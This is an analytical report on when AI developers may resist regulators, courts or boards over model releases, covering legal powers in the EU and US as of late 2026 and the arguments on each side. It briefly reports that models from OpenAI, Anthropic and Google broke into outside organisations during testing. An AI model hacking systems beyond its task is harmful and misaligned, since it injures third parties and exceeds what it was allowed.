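# When AI developers may legitimately resist regulators or boards over the release of a model

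## Who can stop an AI release, and how developers resist

A regulator, a court or a company's own board may tell an AI developer to hold back a model it wants to release. This report is about when the developer has a right to resist, and by what means. Such disputes mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In this report, an *overseer* is any body outside the firm's management with power over its release decisions, including regulators, other government departments, courts and the firm's own board. An *intervention* is an overseer's order, request or decision to stop, delay, restrict or change a release. *Resistance* is anything a developer does to avoid, delay, reverse or weaken an intervention, from a letter of complaint to a campaign to abolish the overseer.

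### What a release decision covers

Releasing a model involves a series of decisions about who gets what access. A developer can open the model to the public through an app or an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends it requests). It can also stage access. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, let only a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it. A developer can publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. It can put conditions on what customers may do, in a contract or in the training itself. It can also withdraw the model later, for everyone or for some users.

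A developer can withdraw a model that only it hosts, but once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. An overseer who wants to stop an open-weight release therefore has to act beforehand, usually on less evidence. Publishing the weights is also a drastic way to resist, because no later court ruling can undo it.

### Who can intervene, as of late 2026

The European Union has the clearest power to take a model off a market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission may ask for documents (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 91*), test a model through an API or with access to its source code (*Article 92*), and request that the provider restrict,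 withdraw or recall it (*Article 93*). A provider that ignores such a request can be fined under Article 101. Before making the request, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any safety commitments offered there binding.

So far, the Commission is known only to have asked for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, and that a group of NGOs, researchers and members of the European Parliament was urging it to use all its enforcement powers, up to market removal and fines.

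The United States has nothing like this at federal level. On 2 December Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still reported an "absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The federal government has a voluntary scheme and some tools that officials have borrowed from other fields. The White House created the scheme on 2 June 2026 through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing, and the legal journal Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute. Officials settled the details of the scheme in August but withheld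 them. They were still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and a month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, was still asking which models they covered.

The government has stronger powers under laws that were not written for AI. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a product reaches foreigners, and the department can impose that requirement on a single company by letter. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which HSF Kramer noted was the first time the government had restricted foreign access to frontier models in this way. Procurement law lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of defence work. These powers make the voluntary scheme look less voluntary, and the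 Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only". A firm may still legally refuse, but its lawyers would have to warn it that an export order could follow at short notice.

A direct federal power to halt a release exists only in bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents.

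California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's, from 2025, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is much the same and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both rely on disclosure and fines, and neither requires developers to get permission before a release. No federal statute overrides state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (29 November 2026) describes attempts to override them through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. One of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but her Republican co-author has not signed on, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

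Courts rarely begin an intervention; they mostly decide whether one stands, and they can disagree. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California set aside one designation on 27 August, and on 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The rulings differed partly because of the statutes' wording, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. One statute requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive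 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably grant it.

In theory, a company's directors can stop any release because they appoint and dismiss the chief executive. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. Each company's promises included an independent board committee to oversee its safety auditors' reports. The accord is not legally binding and, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, names no agency to supervise compliance. Such a committee is useful for reading audit reports and making sure managers fix the problems, but it would not necessarily have the power to hold a model back.

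### Legitimacy, accountability and who knows what

*Legitimacy* means having the right to use a power, not just having the power. Political theorists use the word in two senses. In the normative sense, an overseer has legitimacy if it really has the right to decide, and a developer's resistance has legitimacy if the developer really has the right to resist. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a claim to that right is legitimate if people accept it. A claim can easily be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Six companies signed the White House accord, which is evidence that they accept its terms but not that the terms give the decision to the right people. Similarly, a firm that wins public sympathy by defying an unpopular government gains only descriptive legitimacy. A court ruling does not settle the normative question either. The judges in Washington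 decided what a procurement statute allows the Pentagon to do, and a statute can allow unwise or unfair things.

*Accountability* is one of the main grounds on which an overseer can claim the right to decide. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the usual definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor is accountable when it has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the EU, the model provider is the actor, the Commission is the forum, and the consequences are fines and withdrawal of the model.

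The White House accord fits Bovens's test poorly. The forum is an auditor the company picks and a committee of the company's own board, and President Trump said the firms are "going to be policing each other" (quoted in Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). However, Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that a public promise may allow the Federal Trade Commission to punish a firm that breaks it. Bovens's test also applies to overseers. A department that acts under unpublished rules and gives no reasons is hard to question, and a developer who takes it to court is, in part, making it explain itself.

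The third term is *information asymmetry*, which means that the developer knows more about its model than the overseer does. The developer trained the model, ran the tests and sees how customers use it. The overseer therefore has reason to listen when the developer calls an intervention technically mistaken, but it may be unable to check the claim, which is equally a reason not to take the developer's word for it. The open letter that Uuk summarises makes this complaint about Europe, where the heaviest obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. Sometimes the government knows more than the developer. The American order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and has officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so the government may know of a danger and not tell the developer.

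### Five forms of resistance

Developers resist in five ways, some much easier to defend than others.

- *Objection* means saying that an intervention is mistaken while complying with it. In June 2026 OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom the government had vetted, apparently with stated reservations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.
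- *Challenge* means using an appeal, a review or a court to have the intervention reversed, as Anthropic did with its two suits over the supply-chain designations.
- *Refusal* means openly declining to comply. Anthropic did this earlier in the same dispute, when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude and the company said no.
- *Evasion* means failing to comply while hiding it, or withholding information that the overseer needs. The textbook case comes from the car industry, where Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust for as long as the test lasted.
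- *Displacement* means removing, replacing or weakening the overseer. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were on their way out.

How a developer resists matters as much as why, because its reasons may be wrong. Suppose a developer sincerely believes that an overseer has exaggerated the danger of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If the developer objects but complies, the public is not harmed if it is wrong, and the release is delayed if it is right. Delay can do real harm. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of Anthropic's models in June. If the developer refuses to comply, other people bear the risk of its error. If it evades the overseer, nobody may ever find out who was right.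 If it displaces the overseer, it also wins later disputes, including those in which its reasons are bad. Challenging the decision is a fairly good option by this standard, because someone else decides the question and the developer can lose, as Anthropic did in Washington.

However, compliance is not always the cautious choice. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on Claude, and a developer that complies with such a demand may itself do harm.

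### Bills, orders and voluntary schemes

People arguing about resistance often conflate three situations in which the developer's duties differ. The first is opposition to a proposed law, which is ordinary politics. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group's case may well be self-interested, and its estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 rests on its own assumptions. But arguing against a bill, even poorly, is not disobedience. Lobbying becomes displacement when it targets a power that an overseer already holds, and campaigning for a federal statute to cancel state laws already in force comes close to that.

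Once an overseer has issued an order, the developer has a duty to obey it. If the developer sues, it can either comply until the court rules or carry on as before. Only complying keeps the overseer's decision in effect during the case.

Declining a voluntary scheme formally breaches no duty. Under the American executive order, companies can choose whether to take part, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In Europe, a provider may decline to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but Mätzler explains that the AI Office then expects it to comply with the code's three chapters in some other way. Declining the American scheme should therefore carry no penalty. If officials punish a firm for declining, they have in effect issued an order without the legal basis or route of appeal that an order should have.

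### Three views and four questions

People tend to hold one of three views on when developers may resist. Some think outside control should prevail even when the overseer is mistaken, because a firm should not judge its own case. Others would leave the decision with the developer, because it knows the model best. A third group generally accepts outside control but thinks a developer may refuse harmful or unlawful demands. The choice among these views depends heavily on four disputed questions: how much weight to give a technical claim from a firm that stands to profit; whether Anthropic's technical objection in the Fable 5 case was sound; whether a board can in practice overrule the managers it oversees; and whether a defect in the overseer's procedure entitles a developer to do more than object.

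## The view that outside control should prevail

People who hold this view think that a developer may object to an intervention as loudly as it likes but must comply with it, even if the overseer is wrong. Going to court is usually acceptable to them too, as long as the developer complies until the court rules. Their argument does not depend on developers being dishonest or regulators being wise. It has four steps:

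1. A developer profits from releasing its model.
2. Much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it.
3. Nobody should judge their own cause.
4. The last word on a release therefore belongs to a body that answers to the people at risk.

### Who profits and who bears the risk

Developers stand to gain from releasing their models. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in a record initial public offering, according to WPXI. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. He called the delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also estimated that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer that waits may be overtaken.

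A firm can profit from looking careful. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although one day's trading proves little. Such a firm is still hardly neutral about whether its own model is safe, and an interest can bias even an honest person's judgement. Engineers who have spent a year on a model may well read an ambiguous test result in its favour, particularly if a rival is about to launch.

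Many of the people at risk are not the developer's customers. A hospital can lose its records to an attacker using a model the hospital never bought. Models have already harmed outsiders in 2026, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main incidents. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies in May. These break-ins happened during testing, so they are evidence that models can hurt outsiders, but not that public releases do. They are a reason to want oversight of training and internal use as well as releases.

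The second step need only claim that people exposed to a serious risk should have some say, through institutions that answer to them, in whether others may impose it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts roughly this when he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". The claim does not require every person at risk to agree, just as a new car does not need every pedestrian's approval. If it did, no technology would ever reach the market, and outsiders would lose its benefits along with its dangers.

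### Judging one's own cause

The third step is the old legal maxim that "no man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause", as James Madison, who helped draft the US constitution, put it in *Federalist 10* (1787). Madison thought such a judge's interest would bias his judgement and might corrupt his integrity. He considered groups even less fit than individuals to be judge and party at once. One of his examples was a law on private debts, where creditors are one party and debtors the other. A developer that decides whether its own model is safe enough to sell is in the creditors' position.

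Madison pointed out that legislators are often parties to the causes they decide, and he warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". His remedy was a large republic with so many competing interests that no single one could easily take control. The maxim that no one should judge their own cause disqualifies an official with a grudge or a financial stake just as it disqualifies a developer.

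A well-known difficulty with the maxim that no one should judge their own case is that somebody has to decide last, and whoever does is, in a sense, ruling on their own views. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes this point in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) and complains that people invoke the maxim too easily. But a community that decides which risks to run is itself exposed to them, whereas a developer with the last word keeps the revenue and decides mostly for other people.

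### Why being right is not enough

On this view, the developer must comply even when it is right and the overseer has misunderstood the evidence. Waldron's best-known argument explains why someone might think so. People need a common decision on many matters about which they disagree, a predicament he calls the "circumstances of politics". A rule that gives the decision to whoever is right is useless in these circumstances, since people would have to settle the disagreement before they could apply the rule. The right to decide has to rest on something that both sides can recognise while they still disagree, such as a vote or a statute.

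In a dispute over a release, the developer and the overseer may each be sincerely certain that it is right. A developer that is wrong usually feels just as sure as one that is right. If developers may resist whenever they are confident, careless developers will resist as well as careful ones.

The risk of a harmful release is greater when there are several developers. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe how the most optimistic member of a group tends to decide for everyone if any member can act alone. Suppose six developers each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Real developers read the same research and would tend to make the same mistakes,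 so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10% unless they all erred together. An overseer with a veto can prevent some of these releases. It will also block some good ones, and people who hold this view have to accept those losses.

These arguments leave open which overseers a developer must obey. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, offers a test. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about international bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but much of the test also applies to a national regulator. If an institution has the right to rule, people have reasons to comply with a particular rule whether or not they agree with it. To have that right, the institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also respect basic human rights, do better than the feasible alternatives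 and broadly keep to its stated procedures and goals. It has to give outsiders enough information to criticise it and to contest the terms on which it is accountable. It doesn't have to be perfectly just, and its claim grows stronger as it meets more of these standards and meets them more fully.

The European Commission does fairly well on this test when it acts under the AI Act, because elected politicians passed the law and the steps before a withdrawal are public. An American department acting under an unpublished framework does worse. Waldron mainly used his argument to defend elected legislatures against courts that strike down their laws, so it also supports a power that legislators voted for with AI in mind more strongly than it supports officials who stretch an older law to cover a case its drafters did not foresee.

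### Who holds the view

Two former directors of OpenAI, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued for outside control from experience. Both had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and left the board when he returned. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*, an essay for The Economist in May 2024, they wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to regulate. They also warned that leading AI companies might shape the rules to keep out competitors. Their account comes from the losing side of a dispute at one company, and their successors on the board rejected it. But OpenAI had been set up so that a nonprofit board could put its mission before profit. If they are right that it failed to do so, that is stronger evidence for outside control than a similar failure at an ordinary company would be.

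Advocates of licensing want the overseer to decide before a model is released. Altman himself told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licence. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI developers to drug companies, which may experiment in the laboratory but need their products tested before pharmacies can sell them. Under this approach, research can continue at full speed while a release waits. The comparison is weaker for models that cause damage during testing, as several did in 2026.

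Amodei is the most prominent executive now asking for the government to have the power to block a model's release. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay from June 2026, proposes a system based on aircraft regulation. A government agency, or private evaluators authorised by the government, would carry out compulsory tests on models above a threshold of computing power. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment". The proposal went well beyond the voluntary scheme that President Trump had set up earlier that month.

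He attached conditions to the power, which "must be scoped to the above four specific risks": cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wrote that there must be "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but did not say in the essay what these would be.

Amodei (2026) made his second proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the proposal would now let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases, and a qualified agency would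 set the thresholds, for which he gave no figures. Only frontier companies would have to comply. Diario TI also lists different risks for the tests, with national security in place of automated research. National security is a much vaguer ground than biological weapons and harder for an outsider to check. If the blocking power extends to it, June's condition that the power be narrow becomes harder to enforce.

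Amodei says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). One of his reasons, in Diario TI's summary, is that a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, a concern close to the unilateralist's curse. Another reason is probably competition. Anthropic now makes itself wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and a company that waited that long on its own might fall behind rivals that did not. A developer can therefore sincerely want an overseer to stop it from doing what it would otherwise feel forced to do by competition.

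Amodei also has an interest here, since rules that Anthropic helps to draft may suit the company. Lawfare, discussing an earlier essay of his, advised policymakers to treat his views with some scepticism because he has "significant skin in the game". Still, asking for a power that others could use against Anthropic is better evidence of sincerity than asking to be left alone.

Amodei doesn't clearly endorse the view in full. He wants governments to have a blocking power under certain conditions, and he doesn't say that developers must obey a government that ignores those conditions. On 12 June, two days after he published the first essay, the Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order "standardless" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and presumes it was not what Amodei had in mind.

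### What the public thinks

Surveys from 2025 show that Americans want rules for AI but doubt the people who would write them. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Some 80% chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% chose to develop AI quickly even with fewer rules.

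*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, reports on a survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024. Of these, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Among 1,013 AI experts, the figures were 53% and 55%. On these figures, neither the government nor the companies can claim to be the public's preference.

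The wording of the question seems to affect the answers. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. A median of 55% did. In the United States, 44% did and 47% did not, a less negative result than for the question about "the government". People may have had different institutions in mind, or the gap may reflect a change of president between the two surveys.

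None of these questions is about who should make the final decision on releasing a particular model, and even if one were, the answers would bear only on descriptive legitimacy. Elections are different because they give the winners authority as well as showing what voters think. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports the view that voters in the November midterms showed they were "unhappy about AI". Those voters chose a Congress that may legislate, but they did not vote on any rule about releases.

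### When the overseer is the problem

Overseers can be ignorant, captured or vindictive, and a developer ordered to withdraw a model will often suspect at least one of these.

The most common complaint about regulators is that they know too little. Amodei concedes in his June essay that they often lack the information they need. He adds that Anthropic has had trouble even with rules it wrote for itself, because a fixed list of requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its effort on things that hardly matter and still miss some of the biggest risks. An agency that knows the model less well would presumably do no better. Supporters of outside control answer that the agency should hire experts and test the model itself, or put evaluators inside the company, as bank supervisors do.

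This would help only as far as the developer lets the evaluators see, because an overseer can hardly become independent of the developer while the developer controls most of its evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised embedded evaluators "employee-like" access. According to thezvi, they have so far given less, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another for its own use, and he asks who would audit companies' risk reports and decide whether they were good enough.

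People who think Amodei's plan would suit the biggest companies worry about regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup. He calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and says Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expects the incumbents, who can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and shut out everyone else. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies reduces their legal costs, but it does not determine who writes the rules.

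Regulatory capture is a poor reason to leave the decision with developers, because a regulator captured by the industry will usually be too lenient. The remedy is to make the regulator more independent of developers. The exception is a regulator that favours one company and uses its powers against a rival. That rival has a real grievance, and may be the only party with both the knowledge and the motive to expose the favouritism.

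The charge of vindictiveness is harder to answer. Rozenshtein sets out both readings of the June order. On the government's account, a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak was dangerous, Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model, and the order was a last resort. On Anthropic's account, the order was at best an overreaction and at worst part of "a vindictive campaign". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Neither fact proves a bad motive, but an official acting out of spite is a party to the dispute, and under Madison's maxim neither the official nor the developer should then judge it.

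Defenders of outside control have a good reply to all three complaints. When a judge is biased, the case should go to another judge, not to the defendant. They would therefore demand published standards, written reasons, equal treatment and a right of appeal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process". In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) likewise reads the June order as evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation.

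Developers have to deal with the overseers that exist. Stanton describes American legislation as largely stalled, and although the Democrats take control of Congress in January, they may face a hostile White House. Amodei admitted that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Even if an agency with excellent procedures is created later, developers still have to decide what they owe to a department without them today. Defenders of outside control can say that developers should comply anyway, because a needless delay usually does less harm than a dangerous release. That argument is reasonable when the overseer wants a model held back, but much less so when it wants safeguards taken off.

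Appeals may also be decided too late. In the dispute over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, the courts gave provisional rulings within weeks, but they did not decide the two cases until late August and late September, about six months after the designations. Amodei considers even six weeks a very substantial delay in this industry. A developer that gets no provisional relief could win its case after the model is already out of date. The rule "comply first, appeal later" is therefore fair only if appeals are quick.

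Under conditions like Amodei's, a developer must obey an overseer only if the overseer avoids favouritism and arbitrary decisions, so someone has to judge whether it has. If the developer judges, it is again deciding its own case. A court can judge instead, but only if it can see the evidence and is willing to question officials who cite national security.

Even a well-designed national overseer answers to only some of the people at risk. A model released in California can be used to attack a bank in Kenya, but Kenyans can't vote in American elections. They also had no say in June, when the American government tried to cut off foreigners in particular. In October, Conner was still asking whether the American framework stopped developers from sharing their models with other governments, which might at least have let those governments test the models themselves. The fourth step of the argument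 requires a body that answers to the people at risk, and no such body exists for a model with users and victims all over the world.

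## The view that the developer should decide

If no overseer answers to everyone a model could harm, one response is to let developers decide when to release their models and let the courts deal with any damage afterwards. On this view, a developer weighs the risks itself, needs nobody's permission to release, and pays for the harm it causes. An overseer who orders a delay before anyone has shown harm is taking over a decision that belongs to the developer.

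Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended this position, which he calls "permissionless innovation". In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach, in which innovators must ask permission first. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that requiring permission will lead to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. An article in *Communications of the ACM* applies the idea to AI and argues that governments should intervene mostly after the fact.

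Thierer allows an exception. In 2014 he wrote that innovators should count as "innocent until proven guilty" unless a thorough benefit-cost analysis showed a clear need for immediate restraints, according to Robohub's *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes the exception as covering concrete, near-term threats. But if the developer decides whether a threat is concrete enough, the exception barely limits it, and if the government decides, the developer no longer has the final say in the cases that matter most.

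### What the firm knows

The developer knows the model best. An official who sees a jailbreak demonstrated may not know that a later filter would have caught the output. The developer may also know that its previous model could do the same thing, in which case stopping the new one achieves little.

The developer's knowledge of its model is a good reason to listen to the developer before making an order, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide, because knowing a model is different from knowing the conditions in which it will be used. Anthropic's engineers don't know how well a Polish hospital has protected its records, and intelligence agencies may know more than the engineers do about who wants to attack the hospital. Engineering knowledge also doesn't determine how much risk other people should have to bear. And firms with a product to sell have made confident predictions about safety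 before and been wrong.

### Uses nobody can foresee

Thierer's argument resembles Hayek's argument against central planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, who each know a little about their own circumstances. No central board could collect it all in time, so decisions "must be left to the people who are familiar with these circumstances". Prices let these people take account of what others want without knowing why.

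People also seem to discover what a general-purpose model is good for by using it. A tax clerk or a beekeeper will find uses that no committee would have listed, and a few million users will find faults that a hundred testers missed. If that is right, nobody can meet an overseer's demand for a full account of the model's effects before release.

However, if knowledge of a model's uses is scattered among its users, the developer lacks it too, and is in much the same position as Hayek's central board. Hayek's argument supports letting customers choose among models, which is different from trusting the developer's judgement about danger. Prices also reflect only what people pay for. A customer who finds a model useful will pay more for it, but if the customer uses it to harm a stranger, the price doesn't reflect her loss.

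Developers can also learn a lot from a partial release. A few thousand users will find many of the surprises, and the developer can still withdraw the model if a surprise is harmful. The case for releasing a model to learn about it is therefore weakest for open weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies after finding a problem.

### Delay has victims too

A blocked release can hurt people who will never know it. O'Sullivan argues in *Don't let regulators ruin AI* that precautionary rules threaten life-saving advances in health and transport. If a new model would help doctors prevent ten deaths a week, a six-week delay means 60 preventable deaths. Officials have little incentive to count these deaths, since the public will blame them for approving a disaster but hardly ever for holding up a cure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the broader complaint that the urge to legislate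 often "outruns its justification".

This seems right to me as far as it goes, and any overseer who ignores the cost of waiting will make bad decisions.

But a delay deprives people only of the new model's improvements over the one they already have, and for most chatbot users those are fairly small over six weeks. The benefits usually still come, only later, whereas some harms can't be undone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford goes further and calls the trade-off between regulation and innovation a "false choice".

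### Rivals will not wait

Developers also argue that delaying one firm's release does little to reduce the danger. If American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, the public will soon face much the same danger from a competitor, perhaps a more careless one. The overseer also has no power over a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights.

The argument that delay is pointless because rivals will release anyway works best against an order that singles out one company. It works much less well against a rule that binds every company in a market, because then domestic rivals have to wait too. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody waits, including those who would have preferred to. Foreign competition is harder to answer, and sometimes it will make a delay pointless. But a government can take that into account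 when it decides whether to stop a release, so the existence of rivals gives little reason to leave the decision to the developer.

### Paying afterwards

This view depends on firms paying for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when this works. Liability does well when firms understand a risk better than regulators do, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows to prevent them. It is also fairly cheap to run, since courts get involved only after something goes wrong. It does badly when the damage could exceed what the firm can pay, or when the firm will probably escape a lawsuit.

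Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the firm can pay at most $20 billion and the victims have an even chance of winning in court, the firm's expected bill is 0.01 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $100 million. A firm that stood to earn $500 million would go ahead, although the expected harm is twice its gain. Compulsory insurance would bring the firm's expected bill closer to the expected harm. But if insurers could refuse cover, the developer would again need somebody else's permission to release.

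### The business judgment rule

In American company law, the business judgment rule leaves risky decisions to the people running a firm. Courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues over a decision that went badly has to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in gathering information. Otherwise the court won't consider whether the decision was wise. A board that spent a month on test results before approving a disastrous release would probably be safe from its own shareholders, unless it knowingly broke the law.

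The reasons for the business judgment rule concern investors. Judges are not business experts, and a risk that went wrong looks more foolish afterwards. Shareholders want companies to take risks, and they can spread their money across many companies. They also elect the directors and can sell their shares if they dislike the results.

A patient whose records an attacker steals didn't choose the company's directors, and she gets no share of the profits from the risks they take. If she sues the company for negligence, the court asks whether it took reasonable care, and the directors' good faith is no defence. The business judgment rule therefore gives a developer no general right to expose outsiders to risk, and no grounds for defying a regulator's order.

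OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance investors' returns against a public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware's statute on such corporations, those people cannot sue over the balance, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can.

### Does an ignorant regulator have authority?

The philosopher Joseph Raz provides a stronger argument for the developer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to his *normal justification thesis*, one person normally has authority over another when the second would act better on the reasons they already have by following the first person's directives than by weighing those reasons alone. For example, a walker caught in fog already has reason to get off the mountain alive. If she is more likely to do so by obeying a guide than by reading her own map, the guide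 has authority over her route. She should then follow the guide's instructions instead of treating them as one more consideration.

Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. Raz accepts that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even if most people are. A developer can claim to be in the same position. It already has reason not to hurt anyone. If it would do better at this by trusting its engineers than by obeying officials who barely understand the model, the officials lack authority over it on that subject.

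But a developer can know more than the regulator and still make worse decisions about release. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten of 100 models are dangerous. Deciding for themselves, the developers release four of the dangerous models and needlessly hold back two safe ones. If they obeyed the regulator, they would release two dangerous models and hold back 20 safe ones. The regulator makes 22 mistakes to the developers' six, but obeying it prevents two dangerous releases and adds 18 needless delays. Obeying is therefore better if a dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as a needless delay. A regulator that knows little but has no stake in the release can pass Raz's test against a knowledgeable developer who leans towards release. It can also pass by coordinating developers who would each wait if the others did.

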